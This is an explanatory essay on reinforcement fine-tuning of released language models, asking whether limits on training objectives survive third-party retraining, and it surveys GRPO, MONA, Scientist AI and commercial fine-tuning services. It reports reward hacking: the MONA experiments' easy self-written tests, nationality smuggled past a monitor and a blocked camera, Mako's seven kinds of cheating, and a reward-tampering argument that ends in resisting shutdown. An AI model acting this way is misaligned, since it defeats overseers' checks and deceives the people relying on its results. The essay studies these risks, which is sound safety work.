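# Reinforcement fine-tuning of released models and limits on training objectives

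## Limits on training objectives and how a released model can be retrained

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains an existing AI model further by having it attempt tasks. A program or a person scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it to turn language models, which start out as predictors of text, into agents that browse the web, write and run code, and work through hundreds of steps without help.

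Some researchers think developers should not reward their strongest models for the final results of long tasks. Such a rule is a training-objective limit, which restricts what a model can be rewarded for in training and how long the rewarded tasks can be. A company could adopt one as policy, or a legislature could impose one. But many developers publish their models' parameters (the "weights"), and others sell fine-tuning as a service, so third parties may be able to add the training that the original developer left out.

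### From text prediction to reinforcement learning

Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but doesn't reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning teaches it to do so by training it on example requests with good responses. Developers often add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of responses provide the reward. They then use further reinforcement learning to make the model more capable, mostly on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests.

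*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, documents the whole sequence from a base model to an instruction-tuned model to a reinforcement-trained model, each built on the one before. For the last stage, DeepSeek used about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampled 64 answers to each, and capped every answer at 1,024 tokens. The final model beat the instruction-tuned one on every benchmark in the comparison, including benchmarks whose questions were not used in the reinforcement stage. The paper also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method that most later work of this kind builds on.

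### Four attempts at one task

GRPO is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a model makes four complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same task. One rollout succeeds and scores 1, and the other three fail and score 0, so the mean score is 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each rollout's score gives its advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the model's average on this task.

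| Rollout | Score | Advantage (score minus mean) | Advantage in original GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| B | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The last column divides by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.43. A popular variant called Dr. GRPO skips this division because it can make training unstable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the instability can arise on very easy and very hard tasks, where the standard deviation is small.

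The software then applies each advantage to every token the model wrote in that rollout. Every token of A becomes somewhat more likely in the context where it appeared, and every token of B, C and D somewhat less likely. The software skips text returned by tools, since the model didn't write it. Most versions also penalise the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when scores are only 0 or 1, the whole GRPO update for a task reduces to

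update = σ × (average gradient of the successes − average gradient of the failures),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and a rollout's gradient is the change in parameters that would make that rollout more likely. If all four attempts fail, σ is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all four succeed. On a task that a model completes 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain no success about two times in three. Across some 215,000 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that groups of eight would teach nothing 44% of the time.

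Reinforcement fine-tuning makes a model's occasional successes more frequent, so what a third party can train a released model to do depends partly on the checkpoint (the version of the model) they start from. A model that sometimes finishes a long task provides a usable training signal immediately. If the model never finishes the task, the trainer has to find easier tasks, sample far more attempts, or show the model worked examples first.

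### What the reward reaches

Suppose rollout A made 200 tool calls. All 200 receive +0.75, including searches that found nothing. If rollout B made 150 sensible calls before one fatal mistake, every call receives −0.25, including the sensible ones. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem: one cannot tell from a single final score which actions gathered the evidence, which were redundant and which misled the agent. Over many groups the errors partly cancel, because a useful step appears more often in successes than in failures, but the noise grows with task length.

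Outcome reward scores only the final result, so it reinforces whole courses of action. An early step that looks pointless or objectionable becomes more likely if the plan it belongs to tends to end in a high score, even if nobody has reviewed or approved the step. This lets the method find strategies its designers never thought of, and it is also what worries proponents of a limit.

An alternative is to score the steps. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) distinguishes a signal that is constant over a whole rollout from one that varies by turn, or even by token. Step-by-step reward can still credit an early step for what follows. In the process supervision that DeepSeek tested, a separate model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones.

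TRACE blurs the distinction between outcome and process reward in another way. It scores each tool call by how much the call's result raises the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. A call that halves the remaining gap earns log 2, and one that changes nothing earns zero. The model receives this reward turn by turn, but the reward depends on what the action led to, and the training also adds the final outcome score. A rule that banned "outcome reward" and allowed "process reward" would arguably permit both methods. To have much effect, a limit must specify what the score may depend on and how far back in the task credit may be assigned.

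### The case for holding back

In this debate, "agency" can mean the ability to finish long tasks unaided or a disposition to pursue goals beyond the instruction, and arguments that confuse the two go wrong. A model could have much of the ability and little of the disposition, like a contractor who can manage a year-long project but does only what the client asked for. Proponents of a limit fear that training for the ability will produce the disposition.

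*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes two basic ways a model could end up with a goal its designers didn't intend. The designers may reward the wrong thing (goal misspecification), or reward the right thing and still get a model that has learned something else (goal misgeneralisation). The paper illustrates goal misgeneralisation with an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the end of the level, and when the experimenters moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

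Their most alarming argument concerns reward tampering. A bear cub does tricks for fish, but a grown grizzly can take the fish from the trainer's hand. Likewise, they argue, an agent that understands that its reward is a number in a computer's memory could get the most reward by taking control of that number, and would then have reason to prevent anyone from switching the agent off. Under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-run expected reward does tamper, but this result doesn't establish whether training would find anything like that policy. The direct evidence they cite is of weak forms of tampering in scenarios that researchers designed to elicit it.

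In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one participant offered a version of the argument that doesn't rely on a theorem. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more its signal depends on outcomes, the longer the period over which those outcomes count, and the more of the outside world the model has to act through to affect them. A system trained on a company's share price over several years would rank at the top of that scale. Current reinforcement learning on language models ranks much lower, and systems scored directly on their outputs rank at the bottom. On this view, the scale has no sharp threshold, so someone has to choose where to set a limit. A 2024 proposal in *Science* set it at long-term planning agents.

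Nadav Brandes argued against using reinforcement learning to increase capability in a 2024 essay, *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*. Pure language models imitate text written by people, so they face only weak pressure to exceed human ability, and they reason in words that people can read. Ordinary prediction trains a model to get each token right in turn. Under reinforcement learning, the first token is also credited with rewards that arrive much later, as in the calculation for the four rollouts above. Brandes argued that this trains models to plan and removes the assurance that their written reasoning reflects how they reached an answer. Brandes accepted RLHF because, in Brandes's view, it adds little capability, but objected to "open-ended" reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving hard problems.

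One commenter on Brandes's essay raised two good objections: that models at the time were rewarded for correct answers, not for accomplishing things in the world, and that people would turn any capable model into an agent anyway by giving it a prompt and some tools. Brandes conceded that real-world tasks were the more dangerous kind and predicted that training on them would soon be common. A later review of Brandes's earlier essay, *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, also found it partly wrong about agency, because language models had become agents through the structure people built around them.

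Another commenter compared two models that are equally good at some task, a large one that learned to produce the answer directly and a small one that learned through reinforcement to work it out in writing. The small one is easier to monitor because it could not do the task without the writing. Brandes answered that it is a mistake to hold capability fixed, because the point of abstaining is to have weaker systems. I think Brandes is right about the logic, but the argument depends on capability staying lower. If developers or third parties reach the same level another way, the commenter's comparison becomes the relevant one.

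### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The most concrete design for a limited objective comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set out to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score through a series of steps that its designer would not want. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step t to increase

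rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA adjusts the same action to increase only

rₜ + aₜ,

where aₜ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer gives that judgement without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can still learn long plans this way, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing now from setting up a trick that pays off later.

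The team compared the two methods in three settings. In each setting, both methods used the same scores and differed only in how far they propagated credit.

- **Writing tests, then code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests covered their correctness but not how much of the problem they checked. Under ordinary training the model learned to write trivially easy tests, scored well on them, and did badly on a proper set of tests that it never saw. With MONA the measured score was lower and the code was better.
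- **Loan applications.** The same kind of model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Under ordinary training the model learned to smuggle nationality past a monitor in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely covered expenses, it noted a very low debt-to-income ratio; for an otherwise identical English one, it dwelt on how little money was left over. MONA's model showed no such dependence.
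- **Blocking a camera.** In a small grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera saw the box go in. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in. With a horizon of one step, it did not.

In a follow-up to the loan experiment, the team replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The optimisation was still short-sighted, but the smuggling came back, so making approval depend on outcomes removes much of the protection.

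These results show that shortening the horizon can remove a specific incentive, but they show less about agents that take hundreds of steps, since both language-model settings had only two. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, a model could hard-code the expected outputs. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, one of MONA's designers, why the short-sighted model avoided easy tests at all, given that easy tests can be correct. Lindner thought the main reason was that the language model scoring the tests slightly favoured more thorough ones, so the result depends partly on the overseer's good judgment.

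A drawback of MONA is that an overseer will not approve a brilliant move that looks like a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably never have found "Move 37", which baffled experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues would go further and build systems that do not pursue goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both attach probabilities to their outputs. The training objective rewards accurate probabilities, regardless of the effects the answers have. The intended uses include helping human scientists and checking other AI agents' proposed actions before they take them. LawZero, the nonprofit developing the idea, has since published a formal safety case, which it announced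 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

Critics doubt that predicting and acting can be separated so firmly. One commenter on the proposal observed that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as somebody uses its output to choose moves. Bengio and colleagues accept a version of this objection. A bad actor could, without any retraining, ask a Scientist AI how to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The researchers rely on technical guardrails, security and law to prevent this, so the safety of the released system would depend on more than its training objective.

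### Current practice and the routes to retraining

None of these proposals names a frontier developer that observes such a limit today. Farquhar and colleagues, who work for a frontier developer, advise against using MONA on current systems because the harm those systems can do is still limited and better monitoring should come first. Commercial practice has gone the other way. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for the leading labs, to teach models skills such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel.

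Reinforcement fine-tuning raises or lowers the probability of tokens by changing the model's parameters, so third parties cannot do it through ordinary use of a chatbot. Either the owner of the weights runs the training for them through a hosted fine-tuning service, or they download open weights and run it themselves.

Much of the software needed to retrain downloaded weights is public. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a minimal working example of GRPO in TRL, a free library from Hugging Face, with a reward function that marks mathematics answers right or wrong. Tao and colleagues, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft Research, trained Alibaba's openly released Qwen3 models with their own reward scheme and raised the 4-billion-parameter version's score from 7.2 to 35.6 on a test of long web research. A hosting company can refuse a customer's reward function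 or cap the length of tasks, but a third party that trains downloaded weights sets both itself.

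## The argument that one developer's limit does not bind the next

A third party that holds a model's weights can give it the training its developer withheld. This suggests a short argument that a training-objective limit achieves little by itself:

1. **Source.** Agency comes largely from outcome training near the end of a model's development.
2. **Access.** Other people can run that stage on a released model.
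3. **Cost.** The stage costs far less than the original training.
4. **Motive.** Someone has a reason to run it.
5. **Conclusion.** So a limit on training objectives fails unless controls on release accompany it.

The argument mainly concerns agency as the ability to finish long tasks. It applies to agency as a disposition only if rewarding outcomes also gives models goals of their own.

### Where agency comes from and who can add it

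A direct test of Source would compare two copies of one model, one with outcome training on long tasks and one without, both running in a good harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop of actions). If the copy without outcome training did nearly as well, Source would be false. The limit would still not prevent agency, because the model would already be agentic before the limit applied. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes part of this. It says that a model trained only on human text isn't goal-directed, but that a user can make it behave as if it were by writing a goal into its input at every turn.

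*PRISM* (2026) measured the effect of mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses more selective data. Mid-training added 14 to 18 points to the average score on six benchmarks, and reinforcement learning then added 8 to 12. Reinforcement learning applied directly to base models improved scores much less, and most of those models stayed near zero on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The study tested reasoning rather than long tasks, but its results count against a strong version of Source. The gains from reinforcement learning may depend on mid-training, which a limit on outcome reward does not restrict, and whoever trains a released model next benefits from the mid-training it has already had.

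Outside developers can continue reinforcement learning on a released model. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) took AgentCPM-Explore, an agent-trained version of one of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, and raised its scores on two web-research tests with 50 more steps of reinforcement learning. But that starting checkpoint already had agent training, which a developer under a limit would leave out. A third party may first have to add it by a method other than reinforcement learning. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), models trained to reason at length tended to avoid their tools, and reinforcement learning worked much better after the models were trained on examples of tool use.

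The access claim would be false if competent teams repeatedly applied outcome training to released models that had no agent training and made no progress. How likely that is depends on what reinforcement learning does to a model.

### Drawing out ability and creating it

Reinforcement learning can draw out an existing ability, making a model reliable at tasks it already completes occasionally. It may also create an ability, so that the model solves tasks it previously could not. Researchers tell the two apart with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that completes a task on 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 0.02 but a pass@128 of about 0.92. If training draws out that ability and lifts the success rate to 80%, pass@1 rises fortyfold but pass@128 rises only slightly. If training creates an ability, pass@128 rises from around zero.

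Some studies of mathematics and coding found that reinforcement learning brought no gain in pass@k at large k, while studies of artificial tasks found substantial gains. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) reconciled these findings in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. In their experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had not already covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's competence. The results of *h1* (2025) fit this account. A model trained on gradually longer chains of short arithmetic problems outperformed its starting checkpoint at 128 attempts, on chains longer than any in training. Training on single problems brought almost no such improvement.

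The evidence from tool use is more ambiguous. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that require two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the original model solved 77 at least once and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the original did not and failed one that the original solved. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in five, so this is weak evidence that training expanded the range of questions the model can solve. Zhai and colleagues call the result an expansion, but they trace it to a shift of probability among strategies that the original model already used.

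The dispute is partly about how many attempts to allow. No finite number of failures shows that a model's chance of success is zero, so Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, asks whether successes are common enough for a trainer to find within a given budget. Qu taught three small models to perform two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but, in 64 attempts per problem, never solved a held-out problem that combined them. Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero but raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, to 48%. Gemma-3-1B improved because, according to its training logs, it could already solve 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave reinforcement learning enough successes to start from.

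Qu also gave copies of the models 100 worked examples of combined operations. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the two models that had been stuck, then succeeded on 6% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised that to 45%. These are toy tasks, so the figures can't be used to estimate what agent training would require. But the results show that a model can have all the component skills and still be untrainable by outcome reward alone, and that a modest number of demonstrations can fix this.

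The two readings have opposite implications for release. If reinforcement learning draws out ability, a developer that publishes a strong model without agent training has already released most of an agent's abilities. The main decision is then whether to publish the weights, and the developer can learn much beforehand by sampling the model many times on long tasks. If reinforcement learning creates ability, a third party must supply the missing training with its own practice tasks, demonstrations and computing. Publishing a model without agent training is then safer, and regulators should pay more attention to later training runs. Sampling before release would be less informative, though, because the model could learn to do tasks it now fails.

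One response to dangerous agents is to restrict them and promote language models as tools. *llms as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the opposite policy of speeding up agents and slowing down tools, because if people are going to build agents anyway, better tools would make the eventual agents more powerful. That policy makes most sense if adding agency is easy. It also relies on the risky forecast that early agents would be weak enough to be survivable.

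### How cheap the missing stage is

The cost of training depends heavily on how often the starting checkpoint succeeds. If it succeeds once in five attempts, the trainer needs an average of five rollouts per success. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and each rollout takes 200 tool calls, the trainer needs an average of 20 million calls per success. Demonstrations and easier practice tasks can shorten the search, but someone has to make them.

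Small experiments are cheap. Zhai and colleagues trained an agent on 200 practice questions and updated only a small set of added parameters. But their agent could make at most five searches, and longer tasks make each rollout slower and more expensive. The premise about cost would be false if outcome training on day-long tasks became about as expensive as pretraining.

### Gwern's case that people will want agents

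The early source for Motive is Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern makes an economic argument and a learning argument against a proposal to keep AI systems as "tools", which give people information and leave every action to them.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. The better the software gets, the more an owner gains by removing the person. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, later players chose among the computer's suggestions, and eventually people mostly helped with preparation and occasionally did harm by misclicking. Gwern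 acknowledges that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to persist.

According to the learning argument, agents also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations learns more from each than one that receives a fixed dataset. A robot arm moving at random will almost never grip an object, so a system can learn little about gripping from a record of those movements. It can learn to grip by trying, improving and trying again. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. If this is right, even a customer who wants only good predictions has a reason to train an agent.

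*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* applies the same reasoning to Bengio's non-agentic design, predicting that it will stay behind laboratories that let their systems explore, because passive data often cannot separate cause from correlation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* offers a partial answer, which is that a Scientist AI could propose the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty most and people could carry them out. This would recover much of the benefit of choosing data, but it would also put a person back into the loop, where Gwern's economic argument applies.

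One can also object that prediction on fixed text supplies most of a language model's intelligence and reinforcement learning merely directs it. This weakens the learning argument but supports Cost, since a third party could add the reinforcement learning with little computing. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and may need much more computing to train, which counts against Cost.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more recent version of the economic argument, which is that laboratories are making their systems agentic because users want it. But demand for agents does not necessarily mean demand for retraining a particular released model, because a customer who can buy a better agent elsewhere will usually do so. The motive to retrain is strongest for people who need privacy, low prices or behaviour that no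 seller will provide. The economic argument would be false if capable open models stayed available for years and hardly anyone trained them to be agents, or if people working with tools kept beating agents on cost and quality.

### Turning a Scientist AI into an agent

Bengio and his co-authors recognize that other people could make their non-agentic design agentic. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could set up the loop of questions and actions described earlier by accident, as well as deliberately. The loop would supply the memory between queries that the design leaves out. The paper even suggests turning a Scientist AI into an agent, with guardrails, as a starting point for safer powerful agents. It accepts that treaties and regulation cannot eliminate the risk that a hostile actor will convert one.

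This conversion needs no retraining, so a limit on training objectives would not prevent it. *Tools want to become agents* describes another way it could happen, through the system's own answers. A system asked for the best plan within its owner's resources may recommend its own use as an agent, since it is one of those resources.

LawZero's later formal work is explicit about the boundary. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove, under stated assumptions, that

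probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C measures how far training can increase that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound, R times C, would be one in a million. The argument that C is small assumes that training never selects a predictor for the consequences of its answers. If a third party retrained the model with outcome rewards, that assumption would fail and the original bound would not cover the retrained model. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee also does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

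### How much of the restraint survives

The Conclusion treats a limit as something that either holds or fails, but third parties may recover only part of what the developer withheld. Let D be the length of task that the developer's own agent could complete if the developer trained one, T the length that a third party's agent can complete, and R the length that the released model can complete as it stands. Here R has nothing to do with the R in LawZero's bound. Then

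surviving share = (D − T) / (D − R).

The share is 1 if the third party adds nothing and 0 if it catches up completely. Suppose, for illustration, that D is 8 hours, T is 2 hours and R is 30 minutes.

| Scale | D − T | D − R | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (hours) | 6 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Logarithmic (doublings) | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The third party has recovered 1.5 of the 7.5 missing hours on a linear scale, and two of the four missing doublings on a logarithmic one. The linear scale is better for judging how much work someone can hand over at once. The logarithmic scale is better for estimating delay if progress comes in regular doublings. With a doubling every six months, the released model would be two years behind the developer's agent, and the third party's agent would be one year behind. Anyone using the measure should choose the scale before seeing the results, because the same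 results can be described as preserving most of the restraint or losing half of it.

The logarithmic share also depends on the choice of harness. If a better harness lets the released model complete one-hour tasks without retraining, the share rises from 0.5 to 0.67, because some of the apparent effect of retraining was due to poor software. D is harder to estimate, since a developer that keeps to the limit never builds the agent in question. The measure covers only ability, and a third party's agent could be well short of D and still have acquired goals that nobody intended.

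### What a limit could still achieve

Even if Source, Access, Cost and Motive all hold, it follows only that a limit cannot guarantee that nobody builds the agent. In the example, the limit still delays the agent by a year. That delay is worthwhile if people use it to improve monitoring or security, but much less so otherwise.

A limit could also keep the largest models out of long-horizon training. Fewer people can afford to retrain a very large model than a small one, and if the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can train it only on the developer's terms. The protection then comes partly from withholding the weights, which is a control on release even if it is voluntary and not described as one.

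The remaining reply is that restraint by one developer could set a norm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that only global coordination can solve the race to build agents, and suggests that a safe way to get many of the benefits could make agreement easier. A developer that demonstrated such a way would help even if others trained its released model on objectives it had ruled out. But restraint might instead leave the work to less careful developers, and a norm would not stop a third party that has the weights and never accepted the norm.

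## What fine-tuning services and open training software allow

How much a third party can add to a released model depends on whether it can get the weights and, if it can't, on which rewards the company hosting the model allows in training. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine large developers, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. By then, DeepSeek (V4), Z.ai (GLM-5) and Mistral (Large 3) had published the weights of their strongest models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba had kept theirs private, though all but Anthropic had published the weights of weaker or older models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6.

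Developers change their minds about releasing their strongest models. When the Future of Life Institute ran the same survey in November 2025, Meta's strongest model was Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download. Muse Spark, whose weights are private, has since replaced it.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also sold fine-tuning of some private models. Anthropic offered only Claude 3 Haiku, a small, old model, through Amazon. Google offered several Gemini models, including 2.5 Pro. Both companies offered supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples the customer supplies. A customer could use either service to teach a model tool use from transcripts of successful agents, but not to reward the model for outcomes. OpenAI was the only one of the nine for which the Institute listed reinforcement fine-tuning.

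The Institute designed this indicator to show whether customers can remove a model's safeguards, such as its refusal to help with dangerous requests. A service can preserve all of a model's refusals and still reward it for finishing long tasks, so a good result on the indicator is weak evidence about agency.

### OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning

A customer of OpenAI's service supplies a set of prompts and a grader, which is a rule for scoring responses, and the platform runs the training. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a customer wants o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. Each response contains a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. One grader gives the label 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, a second model scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and the reward is

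0.5 × label score + 0.5 × explanation score.

A response with the right label and an explanation worth 0.75 earns 0.875.

OpenAI's *Graders*, a reference page for developers, lists four scoring methods that customers can use: exact text matching, measures of text similarity, scoring by another model, and their own Python code. Customers can combine these with a formula, as in the example. The scoring model must be one of nine OpenAI models. The Python code can be at most 256 kilobytes and run for at most two minutes, with two gigabytes of memory, one gigabyte of disk space, two processor cores and no network access.

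OpenAI lists these limits as technical constraints and probably chose them for cost and security, but they also restricted the training objective. A grader under these limits can check a formula or run a short program, but it can't access a live website, call another model to judge an answer, or wait for the result of an hour-long experiment.

The public service could reward tool use in a limited way. The customer lists the tools available for each prompt, and the grader scores the calls that the model writes. OpenAI suggests one grader for the name of the tool and another for the arguments. This can teach a model to write the right search query, but not to read the results and decide what to do next, which would require running the search and returning the results during training.

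OpenAI also screens the model after the customer's reward has shaped it. When a customer pauses a job, the platform saves a snapshot of the model, which the customer can use only after it passes a safety screening. OpenAI separately advises customers to inspect the model themselves in case it has learned to earn high scores without giving correct answers.

### Rewarding many steps on a closed model

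OpenAI lifted most of these restrictions for selected customers. *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced a private beta of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, with custom tool calls and custom graders. The company was working with dozens of customers at the time.

Will Hang and Cathy Zhou, of OpenAI's fine-tuning team, explained the beta in a conference talk, *Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). During training, GPT-5 calls tools that run on the customer's own servers, reads the results and continues until it gives a final answer. OpenAI's platform then requests the reward from another of the customer's servers. Each rollout has a unique identifier, so the customer can match the final answer with the tool calls that led to it and score the whole attempt. Hang said this was the first time OpenAI had let models interact with the outside world during training.

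Moving the grader to the customer's server also removed the two-minute limit on Python code and the ban on network access. OpenAI still ran the model and could see its calls, but the customer's server returned a score, and OpenAI didn't need to know how the customer had calculated it.

The talk described four customers, all of which were training agents for software work:

- Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trained GPT-5 to choose which files to edit. It rewarded the overlap between the model's choices and the files that users had actually changed, and gave each rollout its own virtual machine. About 100 training examples brought a five-point improvement and 1,000 brought ten. Planning fell from eight to ten steps to four, because the model learned to make many calls at once.
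- Qodo trained an agent to answer questions about large collections of code. The share of relevant facts it retrieved rose from 0.68 to 0.74. Before training it sometimes made more than 15 tool calls, and afterwards it mostly made two to four.
- Cosine gave its coding agent 30 tools. The company first awarded partial credit, and the model worked on style and tone instead of producing code that ran. Cosine then gave no reward unless the code passed its tests.
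- Mako trained GPT-5 to write fast programs for graphics chips from about 100 prompts. In early rollouts it found seven kinds of cheating, such as handing back the reference code, and added checks that scored them zero.

Cosine's stricter rule made most rewards zero, and a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score zero. Training still worked because GPT-5 already succeeded occasionally, and Cosine used larger batches to catch those successes. Hang gave customers a test based on the same principle, in which they sample the model repeatedly on one task and see whether the best attempt keeps improving with more samples. If it doesn't, training has little to reinforce.

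The seller picked these success stories, and Zhou didn't say what measure Cognition's points referred to. They still show that a customer could reward multi-step work on a model whose weights it never held, but they are poor evidence that customers used the service to make agents work for longer. Cognition and Qodo both ended up with agents that took fewer steps, and Hang recommended reducing steps to save time. In Hang's example, an attempt that reaches an eleventh tool call scores −1, while one that finishes within ten scores 0.7. Some of Cosine's attempts ran past 100 messages before training, and Zhou presented the shorter attempts after training as an improvement.

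### The end of OpenAI's service

OpenAI has since wound most of this down. On May 7, 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on July 2 it did the same for those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Under OpenAI's published timeline, the remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. The public version of reinforcement fine-tuning appears to have ended before that. Its guide listed only o4-mini as supported, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and all its fine-tuned versions.

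OpenAI retires a fine-tuned model along with its base model. It plans to shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and the agents that customers trained in the beta will be shut down too, unless a customer can arrange dedicated capacity. A customer that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the resulting model.

The reason seems to be commercial. The software company Tessl reported that OpenAI had written to developers explaining that fine-tuning is less necessary with newer models. This fits the earlier point that a customer who can buy a better agent won't usually train one. It also means OpenAI could reopen the service if demand returned.

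### Microsoft, Amazon and Fireworks

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform and sets its own timetable. In February 2026 it extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for existing customers and advertised that from April no other company would offer it. Microsoft introduced reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 in which the model calls tools while it reasons in December 2025. This service reached what Microsoft (2026) calls "gated" general availability in May 2026, the same month that OpenAI began closing its own fine-tuning service.

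Foundry's Python graders have much the same limits as OpenAI's, but Microsoft allows one processor core instead of two. Customers can avoid these limits by using an endpoint-based grader, which Microsoft (2026) recommends as a default choice along with exact matching and Python graders. In June Microsoft (2026) announced another product, Frontier Tuning, which the training company Data Science Dojo describes as using reinforcement learning on an organisation's own ways of working.

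In February 2026 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, extended the reinforcement fine-tuning service on its Bedrock platform to open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Customers write rule-based graders or use an AI judge, and they can run their own scoring code as a Lambda function, a small program that Amazon's cloud runs on request. According to AWS's *Access and security for open-weight models*, that code can call other models on Bedrock, which OpenAI's Python graders could not do. AWS describes the service as learning from scored responses to prompts and gives code generation, mathematics and instruction following as examples. Customers use the trained model through Bedrock.

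In November 2025, Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, launched *Fireworks RFT*, which trains large open models for use in agents, including DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The customer's multi-turn agent runs in the customer's own environment, with its tools and data. The customer's evaluator scores the agent's attempts from 0 to 1, and Fireworks updates the weights. Customers in regulated industries can keep the training data in their own storage, keep the reward function private, and run the finished model in their own cloud.

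| Route | Model | What the reward can cover | Customer's own environment | Where the trained model runs | Control by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public service | o4-mini (closed) | One response and the tool calls in it | No | OpenAI | Safety screening of snapshots |
| Hang and Zhou's beta | GPT-5 (closed) | Many turns | Yes, through web endpoints | OpenAI | Selected customers only |
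| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 (closed) | Reasoning with tool calls | Customer's tools | Microsoft | Gated access |
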